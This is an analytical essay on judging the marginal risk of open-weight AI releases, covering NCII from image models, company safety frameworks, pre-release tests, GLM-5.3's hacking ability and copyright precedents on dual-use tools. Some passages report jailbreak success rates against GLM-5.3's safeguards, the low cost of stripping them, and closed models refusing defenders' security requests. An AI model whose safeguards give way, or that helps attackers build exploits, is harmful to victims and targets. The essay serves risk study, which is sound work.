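### When the baseline keeps rising

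Comparing each release only with what came before can hide a large cumulative increase. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful images a day and each new model adds 5% to the current total. After 20 releases, they make about 2,650 a day. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of tolerable risk.

The problem can be worse when models are interchangeable. Suppose ten open models are equally good and any one of them could support all 1,000 images a day. Removing one would change nothing, so the marginal risk of each is zero, even though the images would not exist if all ten were removed. Open weights make this situation more likely because old models stay in circulation when new ones arrive.

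Critics draw different conclusions from this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept altogether. It compares AI developers to a poorly secured laboratory with a 1% monthly risk of starting a pandemic, and argues that the danger from other laboratories doesn't excuse that one.

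The main argument for using marginal risk is that it keeps restrictions in proportion. If ten equally good models are already available, an eleventh developer that holds back prevents no harm and gives up whatever benefits its model would have had. Marginal risk is the right measure for that one decision. But nobody can control the total risk by judging releases one at a time. That requires a limit on the total, which a government could set or developers could agree on.

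As a partial solution, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer could report, for example, that its model adds 5% to current misuse, which is already two and a half times the level before AI. Reporting both figures would show how much misuse has risen, but would not stop it from rising further.

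Another reply is that society can adapt. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. This is plausible for phishing emails, which a better filter can stop before anyone reads them. It is less convincing for NCII. Faster removal can limit how far an image spreads, but only after someone has made it and often after others have seen it.

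### The argument that similar models are already out

A developer might say that safeguards on its own model are pointless because people can use an unsafe one that somebody else has released. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. If this is right, the two amounts of misuse in the formula are nearly equal, so the difference is close to zero.

They answer that inconvenience still deters people, particularly when many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. A casual offender may give up, even though a determined one will find the older model. They also argue that early choices persist. Developers trained image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, on a public dataset called LAION-5B before researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023. The organisation behind the dataset published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models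 trained on the original.

Their evidence for the deterrent effect comes from online piracy. They cite a 2023 study that found removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, and a 2017 study that found moving piracy sites lower in the results led more people to legal sources. Both studies support the claim that small obstacles change what casual users do, but there are several reasons to doubt that the figures apply to NCII.

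People who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but there is no legal way to get a sexual image of a classmate who hasn't consented. The piracy studies measured how many people switched to a legal alternative, so they don't show how many would give up if there were none. That number could be higher or lower.

The percentage rise in legal sales can also differ from the percentage fall in piracy. If people bought 100 copies of a film and pirated 300, an 11 to 14% rise in legal sales would be 11 to 14 copies. Even if each of these replaced a pirated copy, piracy would fall by only about 4 to 5%.

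The obstacles were also different, because search engines made existing copies harder to find, which resembles a hub removing a model more than a developer adding safeguards to a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that removing a model from a hub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users but that motivated ones can still get copies. One skilled person can remove an obstacle for everybody else by building a simple app around an open model. According to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite, the websites of 34 providers of synthetic NCII had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

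The Grok episode is better evidence, because it concerns sexualised images of real people. Although other tools already existed, people used Grok on a huge scale once they saw that they only had to reply to a post. This suggests that a new tool can add harm even when others are available. The number of images then fell sharply when X restricted the feature to some paying users. Some users may have moved to Grok's app and other tools, but many had apparently been unwilling to go to the trouble of using an open model.

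Stability AI filtered adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, but version 1 was already public. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models tagged NSFW on Civitai for the first generation and 186 for the second. Users had mostly stayed with version 1, so the filter kept the new model from adding much misuse but probably did little to reduce the total.

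The company released a third generation, SDXL, in July 2023 without saying whether it had filtered the data. Kamachee and colleagues found 19,015 NSFW models for it. People evidently thought NSFW models for SDXL were worth making even though they still had version 1. These counts cover all NSFW models, most of which may be lawful, and the generations also differed in other ways.

The argument that similar models are "already out" is strongest when a new model is no easier to use and no more realistic than existing ones. It fails when the new model is a clear improvement, and developers usually think the models they release are. Even a small deterrent effect can be worth having. If people would otherwise make 1,000 harmful images a day, safeguards that prevented only 5% of them would prevent 50 a day.

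### Marginal risk in official and company frameworks

Starting in 2024, governments and AI companies used marginal risk in their own rules. One of the first was the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered the risks specific to open weights, rather than the risks of AI in general. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that measuring the marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult".

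When the second number is unknown, the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof. NTIA treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to restrict open models and to study them further. Others could treat it as a reason for caution, because a government can restrict a model later but can't recall copies people already have.

Company frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, not NCII, and many compare a model with its competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did this, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows those six organisations' positions as of October 2025, along with three other frameworks.

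| Framework | What it compares a model with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A competitor's model that has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, and would call for US regulation |
| OpenAI | A competitor's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor |
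| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | It may adjust its security level |
| Meta | The same threat without this particular model | The model reaches the "critical" level only if the threat couldn't happen without it |
| Microsoft | Other tools and information, including open models | It considers the capability that the model adds |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | It considers whether the model adds materially to them |
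| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Open models | Companies can apparently use the comparison for security, but it is unclear whether they can for safety |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Existing models and other technologies | It presents marginal risk as one approach, and warns that small increases can add up |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Existing tools and the best closed models | More capable models need more testing before release |

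Several companies loosened their positions over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed such a step only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score for letting comparisons with competitors justify releasing a model.

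Williams and colleagues point out that it is unusual to judge safety against the least careful competitor. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators also use comparisons, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the standard gets stricter as technology improves. Comparing a model with the least careful competitor loosens the standard instead, and a single careless release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once.

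They also doubt that companies can make the comparison accurately, since outsiders often can't tell what a competitor's model can do or which safeguards it has. This is less of a problem when the competitor's model is open, because anyone can download and test it. But they note that lower safeguards leave the total risk unchanged only if the risk doesn't grow with the number of users. The risk from NCII clearly does grow with the number of users, as Grok showed.

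The EU code's clause applies only to security measures, which mainly protect a model from theft. There is little point in guarding weights that are no more capable than ones anyone can download. A developer can't use the clause to argue that publishing new weights is safe.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, is the most detailed of these frameworks for open models. Under it, a model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodically reviewing whether successive releases have raised the total risk enough to justify a stricter threshold, which partly answers the "boiling frog" objection.

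This scale is designed for general-purpose models near the frontier and would work badly for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). An image model that runs on a phone and is years behind the best closed systems can still be the easiest way to make sexual images of a particular person.

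## Rare and severe misuse that usage data miss

Usage records are most informative about frequent misuse. In one week, AI Forensics' decoy editors received hundreds of requests to sexualise the person in a picture. Very few people will ever try to shut down a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, but one success could do more harm than everything else people do with a model.

Rare, severe misuse barely shows up in a use distribution, which counts every use equally. Suppose people use a model 10 million times. One use in 100 does 1 unit of harm, and one in a million does 100,000 units. The common misuse happens 100,000 times and does 100,000 units of harm in total. The rare misuse happens 10 times, or in 0.0001% of uses, but does a million units in total.

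### The rule of three

Researchers who sample a model's use to look for rare misuse will usually find none. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result. If a fraction $p$ of all uses are misuse, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen uses include no misuse is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

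$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If researchers check 10,000 uses and find no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Over 10 million uses, that rate would mean 3,000 cases of misuse. A developer might tolerate that many spam emails, but the same number of serious cyberattacks would be a disaster. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million, researchers would need to check 30 million uses and find no misuse.

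This limit is optimistic, because it holds only if offenders are as likely as other users to appear in the sample. People planning a serious crime have good reason to avoid hosted services that keep logs. If they are a tenth as likely as other users to appear, the limit rises to about 0.3%, or 30,000 events. If they run the model only on their own machines, the sample sets no limit.

The calculation also assumes that researchers recognise every case they see. Someone planning a cyberattack may send a series of requests that each look like ordinary programming. If a classifier misses half of the cases, the limit doubles. A more sensitive classifier would miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless uses, reviewers checking 10 million uses would have to separate perhaps 10 real cases from about 10,000 false alarms.

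### Testing a model before release

Developers can instead test what a model could do for a capable attacker, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of open models had often reported how frequently a model refused dangerous requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such figures describe only the released version, which anyone can alter.

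OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of $1 million or more, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To play that attacker, they made one copy of the model that almost never refused and trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish any of these copies.

In biology, the researchers compared the adapted model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In hacking, they compared it only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the risk level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

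The adapted model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit. It was generally the best of the open models, but often only by a small margin. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. In hacking, the adapted model scored below o3 on contest problems, and neither model could complete any of the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints.

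OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the adapted model did not reach High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They also recommended weighing absolute risk, because small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one (the "boiling frog" problem).

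If such tests show that even a well-funded attacker could do little with the new model that existing models don't allow, that is a reason to think the difference between the two amounts of misuse in the marginal-risk formula is small. The tests don't measure either amount directly.

Wallace and colleagues adapted only their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the other open models in the comparison and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data were limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Attackers can also return to the same weights years later with better tools.

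The tests also cannot show how many people want to attack anyone, which model they would choose or whether they would succeed. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking contest problems. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but that many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

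### What GLM-5.3 can do

A year later, open models were much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, was better still. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws but had not intended it to more than double its predecessor's score at exploiting them. Developers therefore have to test the finished model rather than rely on what they intended it to do.

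Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic ran all the tests on isolated machines, against targets made for the purpose. Vonk (2026) summarises the results in *Open weights, no brakes*.

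| What the model had to do | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a complete exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Taking full control of a program, across 100 tasks based on open-source software | 4% | 6% |

The gaps between the two models are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test and its successor scored 4%, which Anthropic considered crossing a threshold. By the rule of three, zero out of 100 is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3%, so that test alone is weak evidence of a sudden jump. The doubled score at exploiting flaws is better evidence of improvement.

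In a less formal test, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, far less than the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if people conclude that open models are dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and anyone can download the model and test it.

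These tests came after the release, too late to affect Z.ai's decision. The same happened with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June and CAISI finished assessing on 8 July. Tests done after a release can still warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model.

### Attacks in the field

None of these results shows that anyone has attacked a real target with GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the lack of any serious attack publicly attributed to the model weakened the case for banning open models. The weights had been out for over a month by then.

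The lack of attributions is weak evidence, because victims see an attacker's actions but usually not which model helped plan them. Suppose investigators publicly identify the model in one in 20 attacks. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, there could have been nearly 60 attacks without any attribution. Lambert's point is stronger against anyone who predicted an immediate catastrophe, since people would have noticed one even without knowing which model was used.

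Reports also lag behind events. On 3 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a coming surge in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

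In a blog post on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents carry out an attack step by step. Developers made these programs to help organisations test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

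The "or" leaves open the possibility that attackers used closed models, because illegal resellers can sell access to them. The NCSC named six frameworks but no models, and it didn't estimate how many of the attacks used open weights. Its statement is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't connect any attack to a particular model. The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't prove that the release caused it, just as timing didn't prove that Flux caused the jump in deepfake models. GLM-5.2 had been out since June, and the frameworks may have caused much of the increase.

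The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy and so easy to detect. Quieter attacks could be missing from its count. If so, the attacks it saw may be a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers do.

There is more direct evidence of interest in a particular model, though not of its use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicts a black market in hosted access to open models. Attackers could then use the models without owning powerful hardware or dealing with a legitimate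 provider, so records of misuse may not improve.

### Defenders use the same models

Security teams also need to find flaws, and they often write exploits to prove the flaws are real. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while defending itself against an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, after closed models had failed to help. The author's team had a similar experience when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests. For example, Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker.

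Axios reports that GLM-5.2 was the first open model tested by the security company Graphistry that the company considered good enough to recommend for advanced security work. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Closed models can also help defenders, and defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Records of use are even harder to interpret because legitimate and malicious requests can be identical. A browser's maker and a thief, for example, might both ask for an exploit for the same bug. Even with a complete log of requests, researchers could not tell what share was misuse without knowing who sent them and what they did with the answers.

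### When observed shares should count

The weight an observed share deserves depends on how often the misuse happens and how much harm one case does. A developer can start by dividing the number of cases it could tolerate by the number of uses it expects. If it could tolerate 1,000 fraudulent emails in 10 million uses, the tolerable rate is one in 10,000, and a sample of 30,000 uses with no fraud would be informative. If it could tolerate no more than one major cyberattack, it would need a sample of 30 million uses. Either way, it also has to ask whether offenders would appear in the sample at all.

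| Kind of misuse | Weight of the observed share | What else to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, with each case harming one or a few people, such as NCII or petty fraud | Heavy, after allowing for hidden use | Surveys of victims, and counts from before the release |
| Occasional and serious, such as break-ins at large organisations | Light | Incident reports, and tests of what the model can do |
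| Rare and potentially catastrophic, such as biological weapons | None | Tests of versions adapted for harm, before release |

Observed shares fail when misuse is so rare that a sample would probably contain none, and so harmful that a developer can't wait for the first case. Some severe misuse is frequent enough to observe. CSAM is among the most severe kinds, and the decoy editors recorded about 53 requests targeting apparent minors in a week.

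A confirmed case also deserves more weight than a low share. Finding no biological misuse in 10,000 requests is no reassurance, but one confirmed attempt would be important evidence because it would show that somebody is willing to try. For break-ins, the number of known cases is a minimum, even when nobody can estimate the total.

A single capable language model can fall into all three rows, because it can write fraudulent emails, help someone break into a company and answer questions about dangerous viruses. Its developer could use hosted logs to estimate the fraud, but those logs should not affect the developer's judgement about the viruses.

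## Whether good uses excuse bad ones

A developer that has estimated how much harm a release would add can still argue that the model's good uses justify releasing it. This is the dual-use argument. A tool is "dual-use" if people can use it for both good and harm, and nearly every capable AI model fits that definition.

An image generator is a general tool, like a camera. Most people use it for art, advertising, design or fun, and they keep finding good uses that its maker never thought of. Some people choose to make NCII with it, often knowing that they are breaking the law or the model's licence. When someone writes a blackmail letter, the police arrest the writer, not the company that made the pen. If makers had to answer for everything their users did, nobody would release a general tool, and the public would lose all its good uses to obstruct a few offenders. Makers should therefore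 be free to release such tools.

The argument contains three claims:

- Tools are neutral, so whether a model does good or harm depends only on the people who use it.
- Responsibility for misuse lies with the user.
- The benefits outweigh the harms.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A tool that isn't neutral, for example, might still do far more good than harm.

### Neutral tools

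A model is neutral in the sense that it has no intentions and the same weights can produce a landscape or a sexual deepfake. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that the maker's choices don't affect how much harm people do with the tool. If that were true, similar people would do about as much harm with one design as with another.

The evidence suggests that developers can reduce misuse. People made far fewer NSFW models for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had filtered training data, than for version 1, and misuse of Grok fell after X restricted the feature being misused.

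Some models are also much less neutral than others. People can use a base model for almost any kind of picture, but a LoRA trained on explicit pictures of one actress has a far narrower range. Someone could use it to make an ordinary portrait, but few people would download it for that.

A defender of the argument can reply that makers could reduce the harm from almost any tool by making it less useful. That is often true, but it is a point about weighing a tool's benefits against its harms, and it doesn't depend on tools being neutral.

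### The user's responsibility

Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate is the person most to blame for it, but other people can also be to blame without making that person any less so. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave an example in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court copyright case. If I hand you a gun knowing for certain that you will shoot someone, a court can hold me liable for helping, even if I didn't want anybody shot.

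How much the helper knows makes a big difference. Sotomayor also recalled a 2025 case in which the Court rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers almost certainly knew that some sales of their guns were illegal, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that they had helped with. Similarly, the developer of a base model can be sure that somebody will make NCII with it, but doesn't know who. A hub that leaves a model up after someone has reported it for NCII knows much more. The claim that the user is responsible is therefore a better defense for the developer than for the hub.

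Ethics can demand more than the law does. The doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen. It excuses foreseen harm only if the good is important enough to justify it, and many versions also require people to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. By this standard, a developer that regrets the NCII made with its model has done less wrong than someone who trains a LoRA to make it, but the developer still has to show that the benefits were large enough and that it took reasonable precautions.

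### Sony and the video recorder

American judges have argued over the same question with actual figures for good and bad use. In 1976 the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony, whose Betamax recorder let people tape television programmes at home. The studios wanted damages from Sony and an order to stop it from selling the machine, but asked for nothing from the viewers.

The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, the seller of an ordinary product isn't liable for its buyers' infringement if the product also has substantial lawful uses. A recorder "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses" to qualify.

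Sony and the studios had both surveyed several hundred owners in 1978. Most used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme to watch once later and then erase. In Sony's survey, sports made up 7.3% of use, and the main leagues testified that they didn't mind the recording. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) that all such authorised recording, including religious and educational programmes, made up roughly 9% of use in the studios' survey.

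The Court also held that time-shifting at home without permission was lawful as "fair use", partly because the studios could not show that it was likely to harm them. They admitted that it had not harmed them so far. Most of what people did with the machine was therefore lawful, a far higher share than 9%. Stevens declined to say how large the lawful share had to be.

### Ten per cent of files

Two decades later, film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away software for swapping files directly between users' computers. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A statistician hired by the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted.

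All nine justices agreed that the lawsuit could go ahead, for reasons unrelated to this percentage. Six of them also discussed whether the remaining 10% was enough to protect the software under the Sony rule, and they split three to three.

Breyer, joined by Stevens and one other justice, thought the share of lawful use was enough. The statistician had classed 75% of the files as infringing and 15% as likely infringing. That left about 10%, close to the 9% of recording that was authorised in Sony. He accepted that 10% might be too little if it would never grow, but he expected lawful sharing to grow as people put more free music, films, books and software online.

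Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also joined by two other justices, disagreed in a separate opinion that FindLaw reproduces with the Court's. Sony's customers had mostly used their machines for time-shifting, which the Court held to be lawful. Nobody had shown comparable lawful use of Grokster. Ginsburg added that even a large number of lawful copies might be a tiny share of the total.

Ginsburg's comparison is better, because the 9% left out most of the lawful use in Sony. The two percentages also measure different things, since the 9% is a share of the recordings people made, while the 10% is a share of the files available. In the 10%, a free copy of Shakespeare that nobody downloaded counted as much as a hit song. The Court noted that the figures showed little about which files people downloaded, and Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most downloads were infringing. Comparing the two percentages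 is like comparing a share of the downloads on Civitai with a share of the models there.

Ginsburg also criticised the evidence of good uses. Much of it was general praise for file-sharing technology, although the case was about two particular products. The owner of a film archive had declared that people were welcome to share its films through Grokster, but later testified, "I have no understanding of Grokster." Developers of AI models make the same mistake if they defend one release by listing the benefits of open models in general.

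Breyer's practical reason for not demanding better evidence was that inventors would face long, expensive trials and have to guess how a court would later value uses that had barely begun. This is a serious objection to making developers prove their benefits in court before a release, but a weaker one to expecting a large developer to examine those benefits when deciding whether to release a model.

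An argument that relies on future growth in good uses also has to account for new kinds of misuse, which can develop alongside them. If the good uses don't appear, the developer can't withdraw an open model it has released.

### Inducement and knowledge

The other three justices took no side on the 10%. The Court left the question open and decided the case on intent. Under its inducement test, a company is liable regardless of a product's lawful uses if it distributes the product to promote infringement and shows that aim through clear statements or other active steps.

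According to the opinion on FindLaw, both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both earned money from advertising, so they profited from heavy use, most of which was infringing. The Court treated the lack of filters and the business model as support for the other evidence of intent, though neither would have been enough alone.

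In March 2026 the Court applied these rules to Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement by people using its connections. In that period Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

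The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Seven justices held that a provider is liable in this way only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough. Law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority "seemingly rejected" an older standard, which required knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it.

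Sotomayor and one other justice agreed that Cox should win, but thought the new rule too narrow. Sotomayor wrote that under this rule a provider could safely sell a connection to someone who explained that a competitor had cut them off for years of piracy.

If the same rules applied to NCII, a developer that knew many people misused its general base model would not be liable unless it had encouraged them. Someone who advertised a LoRA for undressing a real person probably would be. If knowledge alone made a company liable, it would have a reason not to study misuse. The Cox ruling removes that deterrent, but it also removes a legal reason to act on what a study finds. These are copyright rules, however, and legislators can write different ones for abusive AI tools.

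### What copyright leaves out

Copyright owners mainly lose money, and a court can order someone to pay them back. But paying a victim of NCII can't make other people forget the images. Kamachee and colleagues point out that NCII causes psychological and reputational harm as well as financial harm, mostly to women and girls.

The studios also stood to gain from the technology they were suing over. Time-shifting enlarged the audience for their programmes, and Breyer notes that video recorders later created a home rental industry. Many broadcasters were happy for viewers to tape their shows, and the Court in Sony didn't want two studios to prevent that. No similar group of NCII victims welcomes the images made of them. A teenager whose classmate makes a sexual image of her gains nothing from the advertisements and fantasy art that other people make with the same model.

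Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in Sony, described fair use as a kind of subsidy. An author gives up some control so that a scholar can quote the work, and the public benefits from the scholarship. If a developer publishes an image model without safeguards it could have added, the victims of NCII in effect subsidise everyone else's pictures without having agreed to do so.

Copyright owners also have other remedies, which was one of Breyer's reasons for protecting the software. They had sued thousands of individual file-sharers, and the number of Americans downloading files fell from about 35 million to 23 million in the year after the first lawsuits. Cheap legal downloads, some at 88 cents, were also drawing customers away. Someone who finds an anonymous deepfake of herself often can't tell whom to sue, and nobody can offer a legal version to draw users away.

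One reply is that society already accepts technologies that hurt bystanders. Cars kill pedestrians, including people who have never driven. But governments require brakes, number plates and insurance, and most pedestrians benefit from goods and services that arrive by road. The comparison is therefore a good argument against banning image models, but a poor one for releasing them without precautions.

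### The separability test

Even if a model's benefits outweigh its harms, its developer may still have a better option. Suppose a model gives a million people 1 unit of benefit each and does 5,000 units of harm to each of 100 victims. The benefits exceed the harms by 500,000 units. Now suppose that a safeguard would protect 80 of the victims but lose 2% of the benefits. The balance would then be

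$$980{,}000 - 20 \times 5{,}000 = 880{,}000$$

The model does more good than harm with or without the safeguard. But leaving the safeguard out preserves 20,000 units of benefit while allowing 400,000 units of harm. The other 980,000 units of benefit can't justify leaving it out, because users would have received them anyway.

The principle behind this example is a separability test: good uses excuse only those bad uses that nobody can remove without losing the good ones. Taken literally, the test would excuse too much, since almost every safeguard costs some good use. A workable version compares the two amounts. If a safeguard would prevent harm $\Delta H$ and lose benefit $\Delta B$, the good uses excuse that harm only if

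$$\Delta B > \Delta H$$

People who think that small gains for many can't make up for severe harm to one person can give the harm extra weight.

How separable the uses are depends on the kind of misuse and on who is trying to separate them.

| Misuse | A way to reduce it | Good uses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Making NCII with a LoRA built for that purpose | The hub removes the LoRA | Almost none |
| Undressing people with a hosted image editor | The host blocks requests to sexualise a person in a photograph | Some consensual editing |
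| Making NCII with a general base model | The developer filters sexual images out of the training data | Lawful adult images and some other nudity, as in medical pictures |
| Attacking computers with a language model | The developer trains the model not to write exploits | Much of the model's value to defenders |

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is hardest to separate from lawful adult images because, as Kamachee and colleagues explain, a model needs the same or very similar capabilities for both. Anyone can then add a real person's likeness with a method such as DreamBooth, which appeared in September 2022 and needs only three to five pictures. People can also use it to put their dog or a product into a scene, so the ability to learn a likeness has many good uses.

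NCII requires both sexual content and a real person's likeness, so a developer can make it harder to produce by weakening the model's ability to generate either one. Researchers are also finding more precise methods. Kamachee and colleagues describe one that made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of further training on NSFW pictures while still letting them learn from harmless ones. Most such methods are easier to undo. As they improve, good uses will excuse less misuse than they do now.

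Defenders and attackers may send identical hacking requests, but the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that publishes weights gives up this way of separating good uses from bad ones, and should count that as a drawback of the release.

### Benefits also need a baseline

Estimates of added harm leave out misuse that would have happened anyway. Benefits need the same treatment:

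$$\text{added benefit} = \sum_j v_j \left(G_j^{\text{with}} - G_j^{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of one good use of kind $j$, and $G_j$ is the number of such uses across all tools, with and without the release.

Suppose people make 100,000 useful images and 1,000 harmful ones a day with a new model. Without it, they would have made 95,000 of the useful images and 900 of the harmful ones with other tools. The release therefore adds 5,000 useful images and 100 harmful ones, a ratio of 50 to one. A developer that subtracted the images people would have made anyway from the harmful total but not from the useful one would compare 100,000 with 100 and get a ratio of 1,000 to one.

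The true ratio could be much lower than 50. Many commercial products can make a logo or remove a background, but someone who wants to undress a classmate in a photo has fewer choices because mainstream services refuse. If people would have made only 300 of the 1,000 harmful images elsewhere, the release would add 700, and the ratio would fall to about seven to one.

A harmless use that another tool could serve is still some evidence in favor of a release, since the other tool may be slower, worse or more expensive. But a large share of harmless use is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most common harmless uses are often the ones that other tools serve best.

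### What open models add

The best argument for open models is that they allow uses closed models can't serve. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues described several of these uses and their limits.

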